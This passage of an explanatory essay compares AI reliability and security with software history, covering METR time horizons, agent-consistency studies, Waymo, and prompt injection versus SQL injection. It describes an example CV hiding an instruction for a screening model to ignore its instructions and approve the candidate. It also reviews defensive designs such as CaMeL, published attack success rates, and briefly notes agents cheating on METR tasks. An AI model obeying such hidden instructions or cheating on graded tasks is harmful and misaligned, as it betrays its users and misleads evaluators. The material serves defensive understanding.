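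Both were memory-safety faults. The first appeared when PHP ran out of memory while handling a request. Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026) explains that the engine jumped to its clean-up routine even if it was halfway through building a piece of data. The routine treated the half-built data as complete, so an attacker who had arranged the leftover bytes could make PHP run the attacker's own code. In the second, data from one request remained after PHP had released the memory that held it, and the next request could use that data.

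Researchers at Wiz, a Google-owned security company, wrote that the flaws had been present "for decades", as Help Net Security's *PHP2Shell* (2026) reported. The firmest date, however, is 2012, when PHP 5.4.0 came out. An independent analysis cited in Hacktron's *PHP2Shell* (2026) traces the earliest affected code to that version, though PHP's developers have not given a full range of affected versions. That makes the flaws about 14 years old, which is unusual but not astonishing by the formula above.

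People had also come close to finding them before. Vaishnavi Sundararajan, a computer scientist at IIT Delhi, writes that researchers raised the possibility of such attacks in 2004 but couldn't produce one that worked. After the 2024 audit, a developer noticed signs of the out-of-memory problem. ABC Color's *Desarrollador PHP urge usar parches para corregir vulnerabilidades críticas en servidores* (2026) reports that the security team designed several repairs but feared publishing a wrong one, and work stopped and restarted for months. Tom's Hardware adds that the team was not concerned about the problem at first and wanted a repair that wouldn't break other people's extensions. The PHP Foundation had one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors.

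AI then made the danger hard to ignore. In early August 2026 Sagi Tzadik of Wiz asked an AI agent to check whether a known weakness in WordPress also worked against Drupal, a similar program. UA.News' *AI found a longstanding PHP vulnerability; patch released early*, which relays a report by TIME, says that after eight hours the agent had failed but had noticed a problem in PHP itself. Tzadik assumed that the model was wrong, and his team needed several more days to understand and reproduce the fault. Calif, which was working with OpenAI, had begun its own audit in July. On 11 August a Calif researcher reported a working attack with the same root cause as the 2024 problem, and OpenAI reported that cause on the same day. Wiz reported another attack route on 24 August.

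Mint's *Decade-old PHP bug puts websites at risk* (2026) reports that Wiz's team used Google's Gemini 4 Argon, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and its own tool. The models helped researchers study crashes, turn memory errors into attacks and test the patches. Wiz claims that one person did in a week what would have taken a world-class team months. Wiz sells security, so its estimate should be treated with some caution, but the dates support the general point that AI sped up the work. Separate teams produced working attacks within weeks from a problem that had been unresolved since 2024.

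Attackers made millions of attempts after the patches came out, but the damage known by late November was limited. Hacktron's *PHP2Shell & October’s critical CVEs, two weeks on* lists 24 Palo Alto Networks firewalls in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea that intruders fully controlled, plus one internal server. Two of the firewalls belonged to an organisation affiliated with the US government. From 30 October, attackers also broke into Check Point network gateways at Israeli organisations and in some cases destroyed data, according to IntelFusions' *Check Point gateway hack ends in wiper attacks on Israel* (2026). They gained full control by using a second flaw, in Check Point's own software. *Hakerët shfrytëzojnë dobësitë PHP2Shell në pajisjet Check Point* (2026) reports that the company saw attackers exploit that flaw against a few dozen customers.

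This may be an undercount. Jamieson O'Reilly of the security company Dvuln told Information Age, in *Hackers exploit critical PHP flaws in the wild*, that confirmed break-ins usually surface weeks or months later. But the low number also has a good technical explanation. Memory layout differs between versions of PHP, its extensions and the programs that run on it, and randomisation shuffles it further, so an attack built for one server rarely works on another. Partial defences such as randomisation never eliminated memory-safety faults, but they probably protected many servers here. They may not do so for much longer, because Hacktron found that leading AI models could adapt the attack to a new target in hours.

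In *PHP vulnerabilities*, Dave Lee of Bloomberg Opinion calls the episode a victory for defenders because researchers found the flaws and prepared a patch before criminals could do much with them. He wrote this in the first days, before the break-ins came to light, but he has a point, because PHP's developers published a repair in about ten weeks once they gave the problem priority. Getting people to install it was harder. Tom's Hardware reports that the scanning company Censys made an early estimate of 45.7 million vulnerable installations, and that 73% of PHP installations were running versions that PHP's developers no longer supported. On 19 November more than half of the exposed servers were still unpatched, according to Cybernews' *PHP won’t let admins catch a break* (2026). Censys relies on the version number a server reports, which may stay the same after a repair, so the true figure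 could be lower.

On the same day, PHP's developers fixed 18 more vulnerabilities, seven of them critical, though attackers could exploit them only in uncommon set-ups. Going by the descriptions in Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP Releases Patches to Fix 18 Vulnerabilities* (2026), at least eight were again mistakes in handling memory. Repairs in PHP have not always lasted, either. The security company Tenable notes that a flaw disclosed in 2024 got around a 2012 patch for a fault that had itself gone unnoticed for at least eight years. If maturity means that serious failures are rare and repairs last, PHP is less mature after three decades than its quiet years suggested.

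### What produced the gains

The structural fixes came long before their benefits. Windows NT was on sale before Windows 95, and parameterised queries existed before Forristal wrote about SQL injection. People lacked a reason to adopt these fixes, or an easy way to do it.

Web encryption shows how quickly things can change once people have both. Netscape introduced encrypted web connections in the mid-1990s, but twenty years later most sites still didn't use them. Every operator had to buy and install a certificate, a chore that Steve Newman, writing in Second Thoughts, says he dreaded more than almost any other. Then Let's Encrypt, a non-profit service that opened to the public in December 2015, began giving certificates away and automating the work. Hosting companies built it in, and browsers began choosing the encrypted connection automatically, so users had to do nothing. Google had already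 announced that it would favour encrypted sites in its search results, and from 2018 its browser marked all others as "not secure", so site owners who didn't switch lost visitors. Let's Encrypt reported that 58% of page loads worldwide used encrypted connections in June 2017 and 81% did by February 2020.

Microsoft's turn toward security also followed a threat to its business. In September 2001, after Code Red and a second worm called Nimda, the research firm Gartner advised companies hit by both to look for alternatives to Microsoft's web server. Gates wrote his memo four months later. PHP has no owner with so much to lose. Most of the companies and governments that depend on it don't pay for its upkeep, so the PHP Foundation followed its October patches with an appeal for steady funding.

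Automated testing also helped, by finding faults faster than users or attackers would. Its most successful form is fuzzing, in which one program feeds another huge numbers of random or distorted inputs and records which ones crash it. *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities* (Miller et al., 1990) reported crashes in 25% to 33% of the standard programs on every version of Unix tested. Later fuzzers keep any input that reaches a new part of the code and vary it further, so they get deeper into a program. In 2014 researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a memory fault in OpenSSL that had exposed passwords and encryption keys for two years. In 2016 Google launched OSS-Fuzz, a free service that continuously fuzzes important open-source projects. By May 2025 it had helped find more than 13,000 vulnerabilities.

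Fuzzing cannot show that a program is free of vulnerabilities, because it may never try the inputs that trigger them. In October 2026 researchers at Anthropic used mathematical proof to check more than 100 open-source libraries. Sundararajan quotes their report of finding bugs that had escaped "trillions of test runs". She adds that a proof covers only the properties someone thought to write down.

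### From ten years to fifty

How long security took to improve depends on where we start and stop counting. We count each period below from the first public description of the problem, or from release for Windows 95, to the first clear sign that it was declining.

| Class of fault | Start | Clear decline | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs with free run of the machine | 1995 | 2004 to 2007, with safer defaults in XP and Vista | 9 to 12 |
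| SQL injection | 1998 | after 2010, in websites | more than 12, perhaps 25 |
| Memory-safety faults | 1972 | 2022 to 2025, in Android | about 50 |

Improvements in software security therefore took about ten to fifty years, and the upper figure is not final because PHP and much other old software are still written in C. The first premise of the comparison is sound for security.

The later stage of each improvement took much less time. Microsoft removed administrator rights from ordinary programs about five years after it moved home users to Windows NT. Google cut the share of memory-safety faults in Android by about three-quarters between 2019 and 2025, and most web traffic was encrypted within five years of Let's Encrypt's launch. In each case, engineers already had a working design, and one company or a small group of companies could make it the default for everyone else.

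## Whether AI systems are becoming more reliable

Software became dependable in everyday use well before it became secure, and AI could follow the same order. Assessing this requires separating reliability from capability, which is what a model can do at least sometimes. News reports about AI progress often conflate the two. A model that solves a problem once in ten attempts is capable of solving it, but too unreliable to do the job alone. Since 2023, models have become far more capable, and they complete tasks of any given length more often, but they have improved much less at giving consistent results when they repeat a task.

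### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

The best-known measurements come from METR, a research non-profit that tests what AI agents can do without help. It estimates each model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page updated as METR tests new models, explains the method. METR has more than a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with a result that a program can check. It pays professionals to attempt most of them and averages the times of those who succeed. An agent tries every task six times. METR then fits a curve showing how the agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer, and finds the task lengths at which the rate is 50% and 80%. Reviewers also look for runs in which the agent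 cheated, and rescore them.

METR's estimates for three models show how far both horizons have moved:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI, 2023) | 4 min | 37 s | about 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic, 2025), on METR's older set of tasks | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | about 11 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic, 2026) | at least 16 h | 3 h 6 min | at least 5 |

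The 80% horizon grew about 300-fold in three years, doubling every four to five months. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), had already found nearly equal doubling times for the 50% and 80% horizons, at 207 and 204 days. By this measure agents have become much more reliable, since they now succeed four times in five at tasks that GPT-4 would almost always have failed.

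The estimates for individual models are rough. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5's 50% horizon ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours, and the estimate rose by 11% when METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks. Because METR fits one curve to all the tasks, a few failures on tasks that take under a minute can sharply lower the 80% horizon. METR gives only a lower limit for Mythos Preview because its test set has too few long tasks to measure horizons above 16 hours reliably. Mythos Preview was still the newest model on METR's page in August 2026.

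An agent often succeeds every time or fails every time at a given task, so a 50% horizon doesn't mean it has an even chance on each task of that length. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Other models behave similarly. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an analysis by Nguyen and Fithian, who found that a model's runs at a task either all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% they would have expected if the runs were independent.

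This helps users, because if an agent always fails at the same tasks, they can learn not to give it those tasks. But some inconsistency remains. Zhao also cites Merlet Echavarría, who calculated the task length at which an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding in all four of four runs. It was about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon.

### The Princeton study

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University, 2026) measured this inconsistency directly in 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The researchers tested the models on GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require an agent to browse the web, handle files and reason through several steps. They also used τ-bench, which simulates an airline's customer service, but kept only 26 of its 50 tasks because the others contained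 errors. They based their twelve measures on four requirements from fields such as aviation and nuclear power.

| Requirement | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency: the agent does the same thing each time | Five runs of every task | Low in all models, with little improvement |
| Robustness: small changes don't upset it | Reworded instructions, different data formats, and tools that fail 20% of the time | Most models cope with failing tools and new formats, but many stumble over rewording |
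| Predictability: it can tell when it is likely to be wrong | The agent rates its own confidence after each task | Newer models judge their overall success rate better, but on GAIA they are no better at picking out their failures |
| Safety: its failures do limited harm | Another model looks for broken rules | The newest models break fewer rules; on τ-bench, wrong charges and refunds are the commonest violation |

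The main measure of consistency is simple. If an agent succeeds in a proportion *p* of its runs at a task, its score for that task is

(2*p* − 1)²

An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1 for consistency, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. A customer-service agent that approves a refund in three runs out of five, given the same request and policy each time, scores 0.04.

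Over the 24 months the study covers, accuracy rose steadily, while overall reliability, an average of the first three requirements in the table, improved only slightly. It improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways to approach a task.

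These results seem to conflict with METR's because the two groups measure different things. An agent that goes from always failing a task to always completing it has become completely reliable for its user, but its consistency score stays at 1. The researchers designed the score this way to distinguish between two agents with the same accuracy, one that always fails at the same tasks and another that fails at different tasks on each run. Their study therefore provides little evidence about how fast failures are becoming rarer, but it does show that the remaining failures are nearly as hard to predict as they were two years ago.

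Even the finding on consistency may be slightly too pessimistic. The researchers turned off random variation in models' word choice where they could, but reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, don't offer that setting, so some newer models were tested with more randomness than older ones. Most models also score close to the maximum for coping with failing tools and new formats, so those parts of the average had little room to rise. Two sets of tasks, each with one way of running the agent, are also a small sample of the work people give to agents.

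Rabanser and colleagues discuss the objection that a capable enough model will be reliable anyway. They agree that a perfectly accurate model would be reliable, but reply that models are far from perfect on realistic tasks and that researchers keep writing harder tests. This reply is convincing for agents in general but weaker for any particular job, because the job doesn't get harder when researchers publish a new test. For example, if agents' success rate at processing refunds keeps rising, they will eventually process nearly all refunds correctly.

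How reliable an AI agent needs to be depends on whether someone checks its work. The researchers point out that an agent that succeeds at 90% of its tasks may be a useful assistant to someone who reviews what it does, but is unacceptable if it acts alone and fails unpredictably.

### From half the time to 99%

Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute that a task would take a human. He found that this model fits METR's data about as well as METR's own curve, with one fewer adjustable parameter. A constant failure rate would make sense if a long task is a chain of steps and one unrecovered mistake ruins the whole task. Under this model, an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task.

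If *T* is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length *t* is

*S*(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*T*)

To find the horizon at some other success rate *q*, we set *S*(*t*) equal to *q* and solve for *t*:

*t* = *T* × log₂(1/*q*)

The 80% horizon works out to about 1/3 of the 50% horizon, the 99% horizon to 1/69, and the 99.9% horizon to 1/693. An agent that completes 16-hour tasks half the time would reach 99% reliability only on tasks of up to 14 minutes, and 99.9% only on tasks of up to 83 seconds.

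If agents complete a task half the time today, their horizons must grow 69-fold, or about 6.1 doublings, for them to complete it 99% of the time. Reaching 99.9% takes about 9.4 doublings. METR's newer estimate, for models released since 2023, is that horizons double every 131 days, or a little over four months. At four months per doubling, agents would reach 99% in about 24 months and 99.9% in about 38. At seven months per doubling, the pace in METR's original paper, they would need about 43 and 66 months.

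This estimate is probably too short. Ord's model predicts that the 50% horizon is about 3 times the 80% horizon, but METR measured a ratio of about 11 for Opus 4.5 and at least 5 for Mythos Preview, and the original paper found ratios of 4 to 6. Success rates decline more gradually with task length than Ord assumed. Agents therefore do better than his model predicts on very long tasks and worse on short ones, where they would have to reach 99%.

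Ord has since changed his mind. In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton in which the chance of failure falls as the task proceeds. Hamilton's curve has one more number, *k*, and gives

*t* = *T* × (log₂(1/*q*))^(1/*k*)

With *k* = 1 this is Ord's original formula. For AI agents *k* is about 0.6, which lengthens every wait by two-thirds:

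| | Constant chance of failure | Falling chance of failure (*k* = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon, as a share of the 50% horizon | 1/3 | 1/7 |
| 99% horizon | 1/69 | about 1/1,200 |
| 99.9% horizon | 1/693 | about 1/54,000 |
| Wait for 99% | 24 to 43 months | 41 to 71 months |
| Wait for 99.9% | 38 to 66 months | 63 to 110 months |

Hamilton's curve agrees better with the measured ratios, but it may still be wrong at 99%. METR's own curve fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's, and according to Ord, its 99% horizon is 20 times as long. He calls horizons at that level "deeply uncertain".

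Applying the formula to people shows how uncertain its estimates are. Hamilton found a *k* of about 0.37 for METR's human professionals, who completed about half the tasks that took 1.5 hours. The formula then gives them a 99% horizon of less than a tenth of a second, which is absurd. Some failures on short tasks probably come from flaws in the tasks or the testing, and the same flaws would make agents look less reliable than they are. This is partly why METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones could distort the result.

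We also don't know whether the chance of failure falls during a task. Some three-hour tasks are much harder than others. If agents had a constant chance of failure within each task, but a higher one on harder tasks, the combined results would still give a curve like Hamilton's. Zhao proves that a horizon curve of this shape can't rule out a constant chance of failure, or even a rising one. Repeated runs of the same task are more informative. In METR's data, they showed no clear sign of a falling chance of failure for any model, though this result depends on assumptions that can't be tested with the data. If differences between tasks explain the curve, agents won't reach 99% reliability on all three-hour tasks at the same time. They will master some soon, while others will keep the average down for years.

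All these estimates assume that horizons keep doubling at the present pace, and that the 99% horizon grows as fast as the 50% one. METR expects the growth rates to match but has measured them only for success rates up to 80%. The estimates also assume that the job resembles METR's tasks, which have clear instructions and results that a program can score. METR found that agents do worse on messier work, so reaching the same reliability on most real jobs would take longer.

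Retrying could help agents reach 99% reliability sooner. If a program can recognise a correct result, an agent can try until it gets one, and seven independent attempts with a 50% chance each would produce at least one success 99% of the time. But METR's runs aren't independent, and seven more attempts would not have helped GPT-5 with the third of tasks it failed every time. Buyers would also need evidence that an agent had reached 99%, which takes about 300 trials without a failure, by the rule of three.

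### Self-driving cars

Self-driving cars provide a check on these estimates because they use trained models to interpret the road and have the longest record of any such system in a job where failures can kill. In 1995, Dean Pomerleau and Todd Jochem of Carnegie Mellon University crossed the United States in a minivan that steered itself 98% of the way while they worked the pedals. Google started the project that became Waymo in 2009. In October 2020, Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix, 25 years after the minivan's trip and 11 years after Google began.

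Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's computer vision work for self-driving, thinks agents face a similar delay. In an October 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he described progress as a "march of nines". A demonstration that works 90% of the time has one nine, 99% is two nines, and 99.9% is three. "Every single nine is the same amount of work," he said. He recalled that Tesla gained two or three nines during his five years there.

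That is 20 to 30 months for each nine. In Ord's original model each further nine takes 3.3 doublings, or 13 to 23 months, so the two are roughly consistent. This agreement is weak evidence, because Karpathy wasn't sure of his count and a nine in driving is hard to compare with a nine in programming. His rule is also more optimistic than the record of conventional software, where reliability improves much more slowly once programmers have fixed the common faults. If rare situations on the road are like rare faults in a program, later nines should take more work than earlier ones. Karpathy's evidence is his own experience, which can't settle the question.

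Waymo's cars are now safer than human drivers where they operate. The company's latest peer-reviewed study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covers 56.7 million driverless miles. Waymo told Claims Journal (2026) that its cars had 79% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in that study. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* reports 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries and 96% fewer crashes at intersections.

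An independent study supports the company's figures. In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that American insurers fund, published *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*. It reports that the cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, among crashes that people would normally report to the police. The researchers counted 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, or one every 780,000 miles. The 68% difference implies one every 250,000 miles for human drivers. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* breaks the results down by city: the crash rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

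The comparison with human drivers has limits. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that the driverless cars didn't use freeways during the study period, although 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happen there. The cars also often drive empty, so fewer people can be injured in them. Neither study can settle how death rates compare, because there is only about one death for every 80 million miles driven on American roads.

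Waymo's record since the launch doesn't clearly show another nine of reliability. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises an earlier peer-reviewed study that found an 80% lower rate of injury crashes than human drivers over 7.1 million miles. In September 2026 Waymo claimed 82% fewer over 271 million miles, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). The cars had driven nearly 40 times as far, but their advantage over human drivers had barely changed. Waymo may still have improved, because its moves into new cities could have hidden the gains, and some crashes are caused by other drivers however well its cars drive.

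Waymo reached this level partly by choosing where its cars would drive. It started in one suburban area and added cities one at a time, so its engineers could test the cars in the conditions they would meet. General-purpose agents have no such boundary, which is the difficulty Khlaaf pointed out. A company that wants a reliable agent soon could likewise restrict it to a narrow job, such as handling refunds under one airline's policy, and run thousands of realistic trials before letting it work alone.

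## Prompt injection compared with SQL injection

The comparison's second premise is that AI now resembles early software in the ways that caused early software to fail. For security, people most often support this premise by comparing prompt injection with SQL injection, after which it was named. In both, a system receives text that it should only process and acts on it as a command. The repair that worked for databases was to keep commands strictly separate from other text, and language models have no equivalent because they can't make that separation.

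### A web form and a CV

Suppose a shop's website has a form for looking up customers by surname. SQL is the language in which programs give commands to databases. When someone types "Brown", a badly written site pastes the word into a command:

`SELECT * FROM customers WHERE surname = 'Brown'`

This asks for every record with the surname Brown. The database receives a single string and works out its structure from the punctuation. The text between the quotation marks is a value, and the rest is the command. If a customer called O'Brien uses the form, the apostrophe in her name ends the value after the "O", and the database treats "Brien" as part of the command and returns an error. An attacker instead types text that is valid as a command, and the database runs it with all the website's permissions.

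A parameterised query prevents this by sending the command and the surname separately:

1. The website sends the command with a placeholder where the surname belongs: `SELECT * FROM customers WHERE surname = ?`
2. The database works out the structure of the command, which is then fixed.
3. The website sends the surname.
4. The database compares it with the surnames in its records.

The database parses the command before it receives the surname, so if the "surname" is a long piece of SQL, the database looks for a customer with that name and finds nobody. This works however cleverly an attacker words the text and however many times they try, and the programmer doesn't have to foresee any particular attack. The repair is therefore permanent for that query, but it doesn't protect queries that programmers still write the old way.

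David C of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) gives the example of a recruiter who uses a language model to screen CVs. The recruiter's software sends the model an instruction to assess whether a CV meets the job's requirements, followed by the CV. One candidate has hidden an instruction in her CV for the model to ignore its other instructions and approve her for interview. A person reading the CV wouldn't see it, but the model receives it with the rest of the text.

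The model splits the whole prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. It uses all of these lists to calculate how likely each possible next token is. The software picks one, adds it to the end of the text and runs the calculation again. The recruiter's instruction and the candidate's hidden sentence are both part of this calculation, and both can change the result. No earlier step, like the database's second one, fixes the instructions before the CV arrives.

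Developers can mark where the CV begins and ends, and train the model to ignore any instructions inside the marks. One such method, from 2024, is called StruQ, for "structured queries". This makes attacks harder, but the marks are themselves part of the model's input, and the model has learned only a tendency to ignore instructions inside them. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) concludes that such training gives some protection but no guarantee.

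Another difference is that a database doesn't have to interpret a surname, so nothing is lost if the surname can't affect the command. A recruiter's model has to interpret the CV, since ten years of relevant experience ought to raise the score. The developer therefore has to let the CV influence the model in some ways but not others, and nobody knows how to write that distinction as a rule a computer can enforce.

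### Why the NCSC calls the comparison dangerous

David C published his argument in December 2025 because he kept meeting experienced security professionals who assumed that prompt injection was conceptually similar to SQL injection. He thinks this assumption is dangerous because it can lead them to rely on defences that don't work. Developers try to detect injected instructions, train models to prioritise the real ones, and mark which parts of a prompt are data. In his view, all three impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that doesn't have one.

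David C suggests treating the model as a "confused deputy" instead, an old computer security term for a program that has more privileges than an attacker and can be tricked into using them on the attacker's behalf. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, for example by making it check who is making the request. He calls language models "inherently confusable" because he believes no repair can remove the risk.

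Most of his advice is therefore about limiting what a successful attack can do. A company should assume that an attacker who can get text in front of the model can use all of the model's tools, and ask what the worst outcome would be. It should restrict those tools with ordinary software, which applies the same rule every time. He likes a principle from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model reads something from an outsider, its privileges should drop to the outsider's level. A model that reads emails from strangers would then have no access to tools that a stranger shouldn't use.

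He says marking data and training the model are still worthwhile, but lists of forbidden phrases aren't much use against an attacker who rewords the instruction. Companies should keep logs and watch for failed attempts to use tools, since attackers usually have to refine an attack before it works. Companies should also distrust any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection. If a company can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may have to do the job without a language model.

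David C writes that by the time SQL injection peaked, databases had become a core part of many websites, few of which had defences. He says companies are now building language models into most of their applications, and he fears a similar wave of breaches if they do so without planning for prompt injection. According to *NCSC warns mistaking AI vulnerability could lead to large-scale breaches*, by the British trade association ADS, the NCSC went further in its announcement, warning that the breaches could exceed those of the 2010s and continue into the next decade.

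So the NCSC holds that prompt injection works differently from SQL injection but could still lead to a similar wave of breaches. These views are consistent, because such a wave requires only widespread use, a common weakness and developers who underestimate it, and AI may well have all three. But the comparison only gives us reason to expect the failures. SQL injection declined because of parameterised queries, so if David C is right that prompt injection has no equivalent fix, we have no reason to expect a similar decline.

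His argument about tokens convincingly explains why today's models offer no guarantee against prompt injection. It doesn't show how often attacks must succeed, and a model with no hard boundary might still resist nearly all of them. It also doesn't rule out a structural fix in the software around the model, which he recommends researching.

### Designs that restrict the agent

An agent's model only proposes each step, and the ordinary software that carries it out can block it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, who include researchers from Google, IBM and ETH Zurich, base their defences on this division. They doubt that anyone can secure a general-purpose agent that relies on current kinds of model, so they ask which narrower agents can be secured. Their principle is that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action. They describe six designs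 that apply this principle to different degrees.

| Design | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Nothing through the results; a malicious user can still affect the choice |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of steps before reading anything untrusted | Alter the material the steps handle, such as the text of an email |
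| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Falsify the answer about that document |
| Dual model | One model uses tools but never reads untrusted text; another reads it but has no tools | Falsify the information that the second model extracts |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program for the whole task before any untrusted text arrives | Alter the material the program handles |
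| Context minimisation | Software deletes the user's request before the model writes its reply | Influence whatever the model did before the deletion |

For the recruiter, they suggest having a separate model read each CV and fill in a fixed form, with fields such as years of experience and level of education. Ordinary software then ranks the forms. A hidden instruction can no longer discredit other candidates or make the system send an email, because no model that reads a CV can do either. The candidate can still trick the model into exaggerating her experience, but she could get the same result by lying on the CV. The recruiter loses any information that doesn't fit the form. This design is still weaker than a parameterised query, because it limits what a hidden instruction can do but doesn't make the model immune to it.

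The losses are greater for agents that do more varied work. In the safest design the researchers offer for a programming agent, the agent sees outside code only as a strictly formatted list of functions, with names of perhaps 30 characters at most. It can't read the explanations or examples that programmers usually want from documentation. The researchers also consider asking the user to approve every sensitive step, but this is tedious, and tired users approve steps they shouldn't.

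Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich built the best-known of these systems, CaMeL, and described it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It follows the "code, then execute" design. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to her boss. A model that has seen only her request writes a short program that reads the calendar, has another model tidy up the text, and emails the result to the boss's address. Separate software runs the program and tracks where each piece of information came from, so it can block actions that would break the rules. Someone who plants an instruction in a calendar entry can change what the email says, but they can't add a step or change the recipient, however persuasive the instruction is.

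This protection can make a system less useful. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, 2026) reports that CaMeL becomes about half as useful on a set of simulated banking tasks when its policy checks are on. Garby's system tracks information in a similar way, with computer-checked proofs that the tracking works. It was about as useful as CaMeL without the checks, and it resisted attack in all but two of 1,296 attacked runs. This suggests that much of the loss in usefulness comes from how CaMeL enforces its rules, and that better engineering may reduce it. Simulated banking is fairly orderly work, though, so the result may not apply to messier tasks.

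Results on the command line are much less encouraging. *INFUSE* (2026), which tests agents on planted instructions from many kinds of source, tried a simplified control that checks an agent's commands on CaMeL's principle, and an adapted version of another system, Progent. Neither clearly reduced successful attacks, and Progent cut the agent's usefulness by 64% to 75% on three of the four models measured. Only a specially trained model gave a measurable improvement. *INFUSE* didn't test the full CaMeL system and limits its conclusion to its own adaptations. The rules are probably also hardest to write for the command line, because it lets an agent do almost anything.

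*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, points out that these controls generally don't require changes to the model itself. A company can therefore put them around a model it already uses. Google has adopted part of the approach in Chrome. In December 2025 its security team described a second model that checks each action the browser's agent proposes and never sees the raw content of web pages. Other software restricts the agent to websites related to its task. Google credited the dual-model design and CaMeL as influences. But the second model can misjudge an action, so Chrome has some of CaMeL's separation without its guarantee.

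Early personal computers had a similar weakness. The processor in the original IBM PC of 1981 let any program overwrite any part of memory, including the operating system, so no operating system could protect itself. Intel's 286 processor added privilege levels in 1982, which could stop an ordinary program from touching memory reserved for the operating system. The 386 made them much more practical in 1985, yet most home users didn't get a version of Windows built around this protection until XP in 2001.

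Today's language models resemble the 1981 processor because nothing inside them enforces a separation. Developers of agents have one advantage, which is that the software that carries out a model's actions is already separate from the model, so they can start restricting it without waiting for a new invention. But an agent under CaMeL has to give up some of the tasks people want it for, whereas most programs could do everything they had done before once programmers had adapted to the 386's protection. Even so, home users waited sixteen years for that protection.

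### Measured attack rates

Meanwhile, models have become much harder to hijack. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with that model in September, reports tests in which an automated attacker called GPT-Red planted instructions in outside material. Astra resisted 99.79% of these attempts, up from 96.23%, which means successful attacks fell from about one in 27 to one in 480. OpenAI also dropped two older tests because recent models had nearly perfect scores on them.

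OpenAI used the same automated approach to train Astra, so a test by an outside company is better evidence. The security firm Gray Swan used 1,810 attacks from its public competitions to estimate that an attacker with 15 attempts at a scenario would succeed against Astra 8.5% of the time, compared with 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that on a Gray Swan test of the same kind, the attack success rate fell from 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Claude Opus 5. Attacks on Opus 5 in a browser failed in all 129 scenarios Anthropic tried. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test it includes.

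Some of the progress comes from software around the model. In an earlier test of its browser agent, Anthropic gave an automated attacker 100 attempts in each environment. The attacker succeeded in 8.0% of its attacks against Opus 4.5 alone and 1.4% with new safeguards added.

The results also depend heavily on what the agent is doing. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, resisted all 200 injection attempts in a restricted programming environment. When it operated a computer through the screen, as a person would, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and an attacker with 200 attempts got through in 78.6% of cases. With safeguards, the 200-attempt figure fell to 57.1%.

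Companies are hard to compare because they publish different kinds of results. VentureBeat compared their safety documents for models from the first half of 2026 and found that Anthropic reported results for four kinds of work, OpenAI gave a single score for one kind, and Google published no prompt-injection results for Gemini. OpenAI has reported more since then. Even a perfect score doesn't prove that every attack will fail. By the rule of three, 129 scenarios without a successful attack are consistent with a true success rate of up to 2.3%, and that limit applies only to attacks like the ones in the test.

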